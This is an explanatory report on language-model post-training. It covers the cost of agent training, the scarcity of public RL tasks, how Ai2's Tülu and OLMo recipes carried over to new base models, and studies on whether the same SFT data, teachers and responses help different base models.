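Agent training has other costs. The coding agent stage needs an isolated virtual machine for every attempt, so the team built a service that can run around 10,000 at once and costs about $10,000 a month to maintain. One run of the BrowseComp test makes over 100,000 calls to search and page-reading services and costs a few hundred dollars.

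Training a narrower set of skills takes less compute but still needs a cluster. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with only 1,200 tasks. Training took 18 days on 144 H200 GPUs, or about 62,000 GPU-hours, and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long command-line tasks, from 5.6% to 12.0%.

Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for most groups, much as pretraining had by early 2023, partly because the tasks are long. In Microsoft AI data he presents, the median attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

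Public training tasks are also scarce. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) points out that pretraining needs documents, which people had already put online, whereas reinforcement learning needs tasks. An agent task needs a starting environment, a goal, tools and a way to grade the result, and the agent must be able to attempt it repeatedly from the same starting point.

Software comes closest to having all of these, but most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had a clear goal and a test, and only 2,294 of those could run. OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and the developers flagged more than two thirds for removal. The 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, and Hall reports that a later audit found about a sixth of them broken as well.

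Feuer says some other companies deal with the shortage by buying private datasets, so outsiders can't reproduce their results from public material. Rufus-Air used public or synthetic prompts, but its search agent trained with an internal Amazon search service. An outside team would have to use a different service and might get different results.

A release described as including recipes may not explain how the developer trained the model. Reflection AI released the weights of its 501-billion-parameter model Beam in October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company had trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens. The release also included "training recipes", but *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes these as code templates for fine-tuning the model. Such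 templates help users customise Beam but are not enough to repeat its post-training on another base model.

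## Moving a whole recipe to a new base model

Ai2 has moved its recipes to new base models several times since 2023 and has usually published the scores from each stage. These moves are good evidence of what a team has to change and how much each stage still helps.

### The first Tülu mixture on four base models

Wang and colleagues trained four base models of about seven billion parameters on the first Tülu mixture. They used the same settings for all four, with two passes through the data and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The base models differed in several ways, including how much text they were pretrained on. The table shows scores before and after SFT.

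| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 0.18 trillion | 25.0 → 32.6 | 3.0 → 13.5 | 0.9 → 8.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 25.8 → 34.8 | 3.5 → 16.0 | 13.7 → 20.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 31.5 → 44.8 | 10.0 → 25.0 | 20.5 → 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 41.8 → 49.2 | 12.0 → 37.0 | 26.8 → 33.9 |

All four models improved on all three tests. On HumanEval, they gained similar amounts, between 7.1 and 8.6 points, so the large differences in their final scores existed before the training. On GSM8K, the better base models gained more, and training on the mixture widened the gap between OPT and Llama 2 from 9 points to 23.5. Wang and colleagues used only 200 GSM8K questions, so the difference between LLaMA's and Llama 2's gains could be noise, but the difference between OPT's and Llama 2's is probably real.

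Changing the base model raised the score about as much as improving the data. On a broader average in the same paper, LLaMA 7B scored 33.1 when trained on the mixture, compared with 28.3 when trained on the best single dataset. Llama 2 7B scored 38.3 when trained on the mixture.

The mixture helped less on larger LLaMA models. At 65 billion parameters, it left MMLU almost unchanged (58.7 to 59.2) and lowered BigBench-Hard from 58.1 to 54.4, although both scores had risen at 7B. On the broader average, its lead over ShareGPT alone shrank from 5.5 points at 7B to 0.3 at 30B, and at 65B it was 1.1 points behind. On a narrower average, the mixture was still 0.4 points ahead at 65B, so the two were about equal at that size. Wang and colleagues also halved the learning rate for the two largest models and cut the maximum example length from 2,048 tokens to 1,024, so size was not the only difference.

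In early 2024, Ai2 applied the Tülu 2 data, which it had built for Llama models, to its own first base model, OLMo 7B. SFT raised OLMo's MMLU score from 28.3 to 47.3, compared with 50.4 for Llama 2 7B after training on the same data. Some of that difference may come from MMLU questions in Llama 2's pretraining data. DPO then raised the AlpacaEval score by similar amounts, 12.3 points on OLMo and 11.2 on Llama 2, although Llama 2's final score was almost 16 points higher.

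### Tülu 3 at 405 billion parameters

Ai2 released Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B in November 2024 and added a 405B version two months later. All three use Llama 3.1 base models, so the 405B version tests whether the recipe carries over to a larger model in the same family.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a process very similar to the one for the smaller models, with most of the changes in the RLVR stage:

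- The team trained only on MATH problems and left out GSM8K and the IFEval-style constraints. It found that this worked better for larger models, but the announcement gives no scores for the alternative.
- The value model, which PPO uses to estimate expected rewards, had only eight billion parameters, to save compute.
- The team did little tuning because of the cost, and followed the rule of thumb that larger models need lower learning rates.

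Training used 256 GPUs, and each round of generating answers and updating the model took about 35 minutes. The team ran out of compute before the MATH score levelled off, so it released the last checkpoint it had saved.

Lambert and colleagues added the 405B results to their Tülu 3 paper. A table in the paper compares the 405B model's MATH scores after each training stage with those of the 8B model.

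| Stage | 8B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.5 | 63.4 |
| DPO | 42.0 | 59.9 |
| RLVR | 43.7 | 67.3 |

Ai2 points out that RLVR raised MATH scores more at 405B than at the smaller sizes. The gain was 7.4 points at 405B and 1.7 at 8B, but almost half of the 405B gain recovered points the model had lost in DPO. From SFT to the final model, the 405B version gained 3.9 points and the 8B version gained 12.2. Using only MATH problems in RLVR probably also helped the larger model on this test.

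Of the training stages, DPO's effect changed most with model size. It raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points and lowered the 405B model's by 3.5. One possible reason is that many responses in the preference data were better at mathematics than the 8B model's own responses but worse than the 405B model's. Nobody has tested this, and an unsuitable learning rate could have had the same effect.

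### Tülu 3 on OLMo 2

Moving the recipe to OLMo 2 also changed the model family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* says all the stages "easily translate" to the new models, but the team made quite a few changes.

The SFT data changed least. OLMo 2 is not a multilingual model, so the team tried removing the multilingual examples, but they restored them after the average score fell by about half a point. For the 1B and 32B models, which came later, they removed examples that mention a knowledge cut-off date, because models trained on them tended to invent such dates. They also kept synthetic mathematics problems only when a majority of five generated answers agreed.

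The preference data needed much more work. The team generated new responses with about 20 models whose licences allowed it, ranging from Falcon 7B to GPT-4o. They added on-policy responses from early SFT versions of OLMo 2, with separate datasets for the 7B and 13B models. GPT-4o then judged the responses as before, so the method carried over, although most of the preference pairs were new.

The RLVR stage also varied between sizes. The 7B and 13B models used PPO, as Tülu 3 did, but the 1B and 32B models used GRPO. After its first RLVR run, the 13B model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model. The team then ran RLVR twice more, first on GSM8K problems and then on MATH.

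The table shows average scores over ten tests after each stage. The last column leaves out AlpacaEval, where DPO had its largest effect for most model sizes.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Gain from DPO | The same, without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 | +4.5 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 | +5.4 | +3.0 |
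| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 | +7.1 | +4.8 |

The gains on OLMo 2 7B are close to those on Llama 3.1 8B, where DPO added 4.3 points and RLVR 0.4. This is some of the best evidence that a recipe can bring similar gains on a different model family. However, the two averages use slightly different tests, since the OLMo 2 team left out coding. The team also made new preference pairs and chose new learning rates, so the result shows that the method carries over when adapted, not that an exact copy would have worked as well.

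On the nine tests other than AlpacaEval, DPO's gain was about three points at each of the three smaller OLMo 2 sizes and clearly larger at 32B. Up to 13B, DPO seems to help larger models more only because of AlpacaEval.

RLVR raised the 32B model's scores by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on MATH and 1.8 on IFEval, but a fall in its safety score cancelled out these gains in the average.

### What happened on the unseen tests

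The OLMo 2 team also ran the unseen tests from Tülu 3, again without the coding ones. The table shows scores after SFT and after the final stage. In each pair of columns, the first is a test the team used during development, and the second is an unseen test of the same skill.

| Model | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.3 → 32.5 | 19.0 → 19.1 | 66.9 → 72.3 | 16.2 → 18.7 |
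| 13B | 29.5 → 39.2 | 27.1 → 26.8 | 68.6 → 82.6 | 16.6 → 18.7 |
| 32B | 35.9 → 49.7 | 33.4 → 34.7 | 72.4 → 85.6 | 20.4 → 33.1 |

The recipe's tendency to overfit carried over to OLMo 2 along with its gains. MATH scores rose by 7 to 14 points, but scores on DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen test, barely changed at any size. The 13B model, which had the extra RLVR runs, gained almost 10 points on MATH and lost 0.3 on DeepMind Mathematics. Tülu 3 8B had gained 3 points on DeepMind Mathematics, so the improvement in mathematics generalized even less on OLMo 2. Tülu 3's problem with LaTeX may have contributed, since the training problems for both models came partly from MATH.

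At 7B and 13B, gains on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval brought only about two points on unfamiliar constraints, but the 32B model gained almost 13. The DPO and RLVR stages each added about six of those points. A team that tried the recipe only on the smaller models would probably have concluded that it taught little beyond IFEval's own constraint types.

The post-training recipe made OLMo 2 1B much better at following instructions, but it did not give the model the knowledge or mathematical ability that the stronger Qwen 2.5 1.5B base already had. As a base model, OLMo averaged 43.7 to Qwen's 51.5. On the post-training tests, it scored slightly higher than Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen, 42.7 to 41.7. It led by 26 points on IFEval and 10 on safety but trailed by 20 on both MMLU and MATH.

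### Searching for new learning rates

A key finding of *2 OLMo 2 Furious* was that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Llama 3.1. The table compares the chosen rates with those Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3. The brackets show the ranges the OLMo 2 team searched.

| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
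| OLMo 2 7B | 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁵ (1 to 3 × 10⁻⁵) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ (5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (1 to 8 × 10⁻⁶) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ (5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (1 to 5 × 10⁻⁶) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶) |

For DPO, the finding holds at all three sizes. The 7B model's learning rate was twice that of Tülu 3 8B, and the 32B model's was ten times that of Tülu 3 70B. For SFT, it clearly holds only at 7B. The 13B model used the same rate as Tülu 3 8B, and the 32B model's rate was between those of the two Tülu models.

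The best DPO learning rate was also higher at 32B than at 7B or 13B, contrary to the rule of thumb that larger models need lower rates, which the Tülu 3 team had followed at 405B. The 7B model's best rate was the highest one tried, so a higher one might have been better. The 32B search included higher rates, and the best one fell inside the range tested.

The paper gives conflicting SFT learning rates for the 7B model. Its list of searched rates marks 2 × 10⁻⁵ as the final choice, but a table of SFT runs described as containing the final settings has its best result at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and no run at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The best run in that table averaged 49.97, while the published SFT checkpoint averaged 51.4. The published checkpoint may therefore come from a different run, perhaps one at the higher rate, although a change in the tests or the tokenizer could also explain the difference. The paper also gives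 two values of β for the 7B model's RLVR stage, 0.07 in the text and 0.05 in a table. Anyone repeating the recipe should treat these values as starting points for a new search.

The same table of SFT runs gives a more useful result about the form of the loss.

| Passes through the data | Learning rate | Token losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Summed | 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97 |
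| 3 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Summed | 49.76 |
| 3 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Averaged | 48.25 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Averaged | 48.18 |

With three passes and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, summing the token losses instead of averaging them raised the score by 1.5 points. When the losses were summed, changing the learning rate and the number of passes had no visible effect, since the run at 4 × 10⁻⁶ scored within the range of the three at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Its extra pass may have made up for the smaller updates. Copying the learning rate but averaging the losses could therefore lower the score more than summing them at a somewhat different rate.

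One mistake in moving the recipe to OLMo 2 involved the tokenizer, which splits text according to certain rules before turning it into tokens. The base models used custom splitting rules, but the team lost these when they set up post-training, so the first Instruct models learned from text that was split differently from their pretraining data. Ai2 noticed this soon after the release, retrained the models and relabelled the originals as previews. The faulty models still improved on benchmarks, so good scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

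### Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid

The closest thing to a controlled test came in 2026, when Ai2 applied most of the Olmo 3 recipe to Olmo Hybrid, a model with a different architecture. Olmo 3 is a transformer, in which attention layers let each token draw directly on earlier tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it at every token. The two models are almost the same size, at 6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters, and each was trained on about six trillion tokens.

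Olmo Hybrid was a slightly stronger base model than Olmo 3. It scored 70.0 to Olmo 3's 66.2 on multiple-choice science questions, and 41.7 to 37.2 on MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, it led by only half a point (55.1 to 54.6).

*Olmo Hybrid* describes three stages of post-training: SFT on the Think data, which includes long reasoning, then SFT on the Instruct data, which doesn't, and finally DPO. The last two stages used the same data as Olmo 3's. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

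| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid | Hybrid's lead after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 → 69.1 | 71.9 → 73.6 | +4.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 → 43.3 | 25.6 → 56.3 | +13.0 |
| IFBench | 27.4 → 29.3 | 29.0 → 33.3 | +4.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 → 18.8 | 21.3 → 22.0 | +3.2 |
| BigBench-Hard | 51.0 → 69.3 | 47.3 → 57.3 | −12.0 |
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 | 66.7 → 72.9 | −6.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 6.7 → 10.1 | −13.4 |
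| AIME 2025 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.8 → 10.2 | −10.2 |
| Average of all fifteen tests | 36.9 → 44.9 | 38.0 → 43.7 | −1.2 |

The hybrid kept its advantage in knowledge through every stage, leading on MMLU by 5.6 points after the Think stage, 4.8 after Instruct SFT and 4.5 after DPO. One would expect this if knowledge comes mainly from pretraining.

The two models scored about the same in mathematics before DPO. The same preference pairs then raised Olmo 3's AIME 2024 score by almost 17 points and the hybrid's by only 3. On AlpacaEval, the hybrid gained more, 31 points compared with 21.5 for Olmo 3. With AlpacaEval excluded, DPO still improved the hybrid's average, but by 3.9 points compared with 7.1 for Olmo 3.

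Either AIME result alone would be weak evidence because the test is so short. But the hybrid also fell behind on MATH and BigBench-Hard, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Why the hybrid may have fallen behind

The architecture is not the only difference between the two models, and the others could explain some of the results.

The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the team turned off two optimisations in the decoding software, which generates the model's answers. They suspect that one of these, compilation, introduces tiny numerical differences that build up as the recurrent layers update their summary. Storing the summary at higher precision brought scores back to a similar level with compilation on, which supports this explanation. Any remaining errors should harm long answers most, but after the Think stage, when answers are longest, the hybrid trailed by only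 3.4 points on AIME 2024. The decoding software is therefore unlikely to account for all of the 13.4-point gap after DPO.

The team added tool-use examples to the Think data and repeated each one three times, which increased the total number of tokens by about 5%. This change is small, and the models were still level in mathematics after the Instruct SFT that followed. It could have affected how the hybrid responded to DPO, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

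The team pretrained the hybrid base model on the improved data mixture from the 32B Olmo 3 instead of the 7B version's. They also used a different learning-rate schedule and a different method of extending the model to long texts. They name the long-text method as a possible cause of differences in post-training.

The hybrid used a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in both SFT stages and 1 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO. The paper lists three differences from Olmo 3's SFT set-up, which concern how work is divided among GPUs and how memory is saved, but describes no new search for learning rates. The best DPO rate varied by a factor of 2.5 between sizes of OLMo 2, so a poorly suited rate is a plausible reason for the hybrid's weak gains. Testing this would take little compute, since the DPO stage is short and used only 32 GPUs.

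The team suggests that the post-training data need adapting to the hybrid. They cite other research in which the strongest teacher model did not produce the best student, and suggest that the best teacher may depend on the base model. The results fit this idea but do not test it, because the team tried only one set of data. A small experiment with several learning rates and two sets of preference pairs would help distinguish between the explanations.

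The recipe is also incomplete on the hybrid, because Ai2 did not run the final RLVR stage it had used for Olmo 3. Generating answers takes most of that stage's time, and with compilation turned off, the hybrid at first generated text at only 0.5 to 0.9 times Olmo 3's speed. Later software improvements closed much of this gap. RLVR might have restored some of the lost mathematics performance, as it did for Tülu 3 405B, so the comparison after DPO may not show how the finished models would compare.

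### When other teams reuse the data

In all these cases, Ai2 moved its own recipe, using its own code and people who knew how the recipe worked. Another team may find the move harder, and may use only part of the recipe, which makes a success or failure more difficult to interpret.

The Instella-MoE team, for example, had to switch off load balancing before Olmo 3's preference pairs helped their model. Olmo 3 has no experts to balance, so its recipe didn't include this step. Like the OLMo 2 tokenizer problem and the hybrid's numerical errors, this problem came from how the training software handled a particular model. It could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the preference data did not carry over.

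Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 recipe succeeded on Hugging Face's SmolLM, which suggests that it is useful outside Ai2. But a good final score is weak evidence about any single part of the recipe. To show whether the preference pairs or settings carried over, a team would also need to publish its scores before and after each stage and its changes to the recipe, as Ai2 did for OLMo 2.

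## Does the same training data help every base model?

Moving a whole recipe to another base model changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell whether the data caused a weak result. Several studies trained different base models on the same data with the same settings. They found that the models responded in broadly similar ways, but that some data helped one model and harmed another.

### Ten datasets on twelve base models

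The largest of these studies is *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025). It comprises 1,070 training runs, of which 1,059 finished, on twelve base models with seven to nine billion parameters each. Six were well-known models such as Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, four were versions of Llama 3 or Mistral further pretrained in Chinese or Japanese, and two were other Japanese models.

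The ten datasets were all in English. Three covered general requests (Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat), two covered coding, two covered mathematics, and three were parts of FLAN, the compilation of older language tasks. In the main experiments, Harada and colleagues trained each base model on 1,000 examples from one dataset at a time, making ten passes through them, and then tested it on twelve benchmarks. They report results mainly for ten base models, because evaluation problems affected Gemma 2 and one of the Mistral versions.

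Some base models improved with almost every dataset, while others barely improved with any. Alpaca and UltraChat brought fairly consistent gains. The mathematics datasets mostly improved mathematics, while Magicoder, a coding dataset, also helped with other tasks. FLAN lowered most scores, except on a question-answering test that closely matched its data. LIMA's hand-picked examples brought no large gains compared with Alpaca or UltraChat.

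To see how alike the base models were, Harada and colleagues put all the gains in one table with a column for each benchmark. About five principal components (independent patterns of change) explained over 90% of the variation. They take this as evidence that the datasets affect different models in similar ways. But a table with twelve columns has at most twelve components, and some benchmarks, such as MMLU and its Japanese translation, overlap heavily. The result may therefore be due to similarity among the benchmarks as much as among the base models.

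Direct comparisons between models are more informative. In them, gains were highly correlated within a model family, even when one model had been further pretrained in another language. A base model's main language had surprisingly little effect on how closely its gains matched those of other models.

Relationships between datasets were less stable across base models. Two datasets that raised and lowered the same scores on one base model could have unrelated or even opposite effects on another. In contrast, the benchmarks that tended to rise together, such as the two mathematics tests, were much the same for every model. A source that looks redundant in a mixture for one base model might therefore be useful for another. This inference is tentative, because the correlations come from models trained on one dataset at a time, and each pair of datasets was compared on only twelve scores.

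The training settings may also explain some of the differences. Harada and colleagues chose them through a large search on Llama 3 8B alone, then used them for every base model, so a model that gained little may have needed a different learning rate.

They also looked at which layers of the network had changed. The upper layers changed most, but changes around 60% of the way through the network correlated most strongly with better scores. This pattern was similar across models. The correlation does not show that those changes caused the gains.

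The study used only 1,000 examples per dataset, so it is a better guide to small SFT runs than to mixtures of a million or more examples. On three of the base models, training on 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage over 1,000, but nobody has repeated the comparison at the scale of Tülu 3 or with much larger models.

### Perplexity as a predictor

The best predictor of a dataset's effect was its perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a response y of N tokens to a prompt x,

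perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss. Suppose one base model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Its loss is 0.34 and its perplexity is 1.4, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.4 equally likely tokens. The response is much less familiar to another base model, which gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, for a perplexity of 3.7.

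Harada and colleagues found that, on many tasks and models, datasets produced larger gains when the base model had lower perplexity on them. Example length was a weaker predictor of the gains. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark had a small, statistically insignificant correlation with the gains (0.11).

This is a correlation across only ten datasets, and the FLAN data may account for much of it. Many FLAN answers are a word or a short phrase, which a base model may find hard to predict. Training on such answers could also lower chat and reasoning scores by teaching the model to be terse. In that case, high perplexity would be associated with lower scores without causing them.

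The rule also has a limit. If a response has a perplexity of 1, the model already predicts it with certainty, so the loss is zero and training on it changes nothing.

### Strong models as teachers

Most SFT responses come from a teacher model, and many teams choose the strongest one they can afford. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this choice in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 19 open-weight models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned five base models on each set of answers. The table shows results for seven of the teachers, all post-trained. Each score is the average of the length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates.

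| Teacher | Qwen2 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 6.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
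| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

Qwen2.5 72B was the best or second-best of the 19 teachers for every base model, so a good teacher for one was usually good for the others. The main exceptions were Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each improved most with its own post-trained version as the teacher, and that version was a much worse teacher for most of the other base models. That result has little practical use, since anyone with access to the post-trained version could use it directly. But Xu and colleagues also found that other teachers from the same family had an advantage.

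Larger teachers were often no better than smaller ones. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than the 27B version for four of the five base models. Llama 3.1 405B was worse than the 70B version for four, but by less than a point each time. When Xu and colleagues repeated one run with four different samples of the instructions, the averages ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, so the Llama result could be noise. Gemma 2 27B was slightly better than the 9B version for a larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

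Both tests use GPT models as judges, so the scores partly depend on how those judges rate a teacher's style. On a second set of instructions, GPT-4 was a much worse teacher than Gemma 2 9B (5.7 compared with 14.9). Xu and colleagues suspect the cause was GPT-4's shorter answers. These results are weak evidence of which teacher is best for mathematics or code.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the best teacher without any training. Their measure combines the quality of a teacher's answers with how well they fit the base model:

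CAR = r / (1 + β · L)

CAR stands for compatibility-adjusted reward. In the formula, r is the average score that a reward model gives the answers, L is the base model's average loss on them, and β, set to 3, controls the weight of the loss. The researchers compared the predicted ranking of the teachers with the actual one, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two match. CAR's correlation averaged 0.89 across the five base models, but the reward score alone reached 0.87. With a weaker reward model, adding the loss lowered the average from 0.804 to 0.798.

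The base model's perplexity alone averaged only 0.43 and was useless for Qwen2.5 3B, at −0.06. Harada and colleagues compared datasets for different tasks, whereas Xu and colleagues compared answers to the same instructions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Perplexity may help identify datasets that suit a base model badly, but be a poor way to choose between competent teachers.

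The strongest model was not the best teacher for reasoning either. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports over 1,000 experiments on data for mathematics, code and science, each with 31,600 examples. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the target benchmarks. The student was always Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which belongs to the same family as QwQ, so a student from another family might have learned more from DeepSeek-R1.

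### Long reasoning and small students

The best teacher can also depend on the student's size. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They compared long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, which included self-checking and changes of approach, with short ones from Qwen2.5 32B. They also compared solutions from Qwen2.5 72B with those from Qwen2.5 3B. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved correctly. The table shows the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

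| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
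| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

In both families, short solutions worked better for models up to 3B, and long ones from 7B or 8B. This suggests that size mattered more than family here. The evidence against large teachers is weaker. Most of the 0.5B model's 3.5-point loss comes from a difference of five problems on a 40-problem test, and by 3B the large teacher was level or ahead.

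Differences between small and large models may partly reflect differences in knowledge. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than the general model of the same size. These student models had already been post-trained, and Li and colleagues found that small base models struggled even more.

Qwen2.5 3B scored 45.9 when a fifth of the training examples had long solutions and the rest had short ones, better than with either kind alone. Li and colleagues chose that proportion using the same tests, which favours the mixture, but the mixture also gave Llama 3.2 3B its best score, 35.1. A team moving a reasoning recipe to a much smaller base model should probably shorten some of the solutions as well as adjust the settings.

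### Choosing responses that fit the base model

Instead of choosing one teacher, a team can choose each response separately. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced a method called GRAPE. It works as follows:

1. Collect several good responses to each instruction from different models or datasets.
2. Calculate the probability that the base model gives to each response.
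3. Keep the most probable response and run ordinary SFT.

They first tested it on about 80,000 mathematics, coding and logic problems. Six models supplied roughly ten extra responses to each problem, and the team removed those with wrong answers. The table shows average scores on mathematics and coding tests.

| Base model | Original dataset | Responses from Llama 3.1 405B | Three times the data | GRAPE |
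|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE was best for all four base models, while the strongest teacher's responses beat the original dataset only on Llama 3.1 8B. GRAPE's largest gain over the original data was 11.6 points, on Qwen. However, Qwen's two scores on the TheoremQA test after training on the original data are identical to those of Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error. Without that test, GRAPE's gain on Qwen is 7.4 points.

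Zhang and colleagues then applied GRAPE to the published Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 data. They found 350,400 instructions that had at least two different responses, counting both SFT responses and the chosen responses in preference pairs. GRAPE's selections beat random ones on Llama 3.1 8B (35.9 vs. 32.8), Mistral 7B (31.9 vs. 28.1) and Qwen2.5 7B (48.6 vs. 46.1). They also beat the full Tülu 3 mixture on all three models, but that comparison is less fair because the mixture lacked the responses from the preference data.

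These results show that training a base model on responses to which it assigns high probability works better than training it on random ones. But the same responses might suit different base models, since a clear, conventional answer may be likely under all of them. Training one base model on the responses selected for another would settle this, but the main experiments don't include that comparison.

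Data that fits a base model closely can still give worse results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, then trained a fresh copy of the same base on its solutions. The copy scored well below the model trained on the original data, for example 29.4 compared with 36.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety. Yet Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B did best with answers from their own post-trained versions, possibly because Google and Alibaba had trained those versions far more, so their answers contained something new in a familiar style.

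### One code-completion dataset on three model families

The clearest success in reusing training data across base models comes from a much narrower task, fill-in-the-middle completion. The model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part, as an editor's autocomplete does. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, built a set of about 100,000 such gaps from public code in eight programming languages. The models learned to reproduce what the original developer had written, so there was no teacher model to match to the student. GPT models also wrote plausible wrong completions, but the SFT runs did not train on them.

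Erfanian and colleagues trained three 7B models from different families on this data. They used the same settings for each model, except for the special tokens that mark the gap. The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps where models tend to invent methods, arguments, variables or imports. A completion counts as correct only if it matches the developer's code exactly, apart from spacing. The last two columns of the table give the scores after cutting every completion to the correct number of lines.

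| Base model | Before → after | Gain | Before → after, cut to length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 42.9 → 61.7 | +18.8 | 48.8 → 61.8 | +13.0 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 43.9 → 59.3 | +15.4 | 48.2 → 59.6 | +11.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.6 → 58.7 | +35.1 | 46.2 → 58.8 | +12.6 |

The models began up to 20 points apart and finished within 3 points of each other. CodeLlama gained most because, before training, it often filled the gap correctly but then kept writing. When the completions are cut to length, the three gains are almost equal. The data therefore improved what all three models wrote by about the same amount, and the gains differed mainly because some models had more trouble stopping than others.

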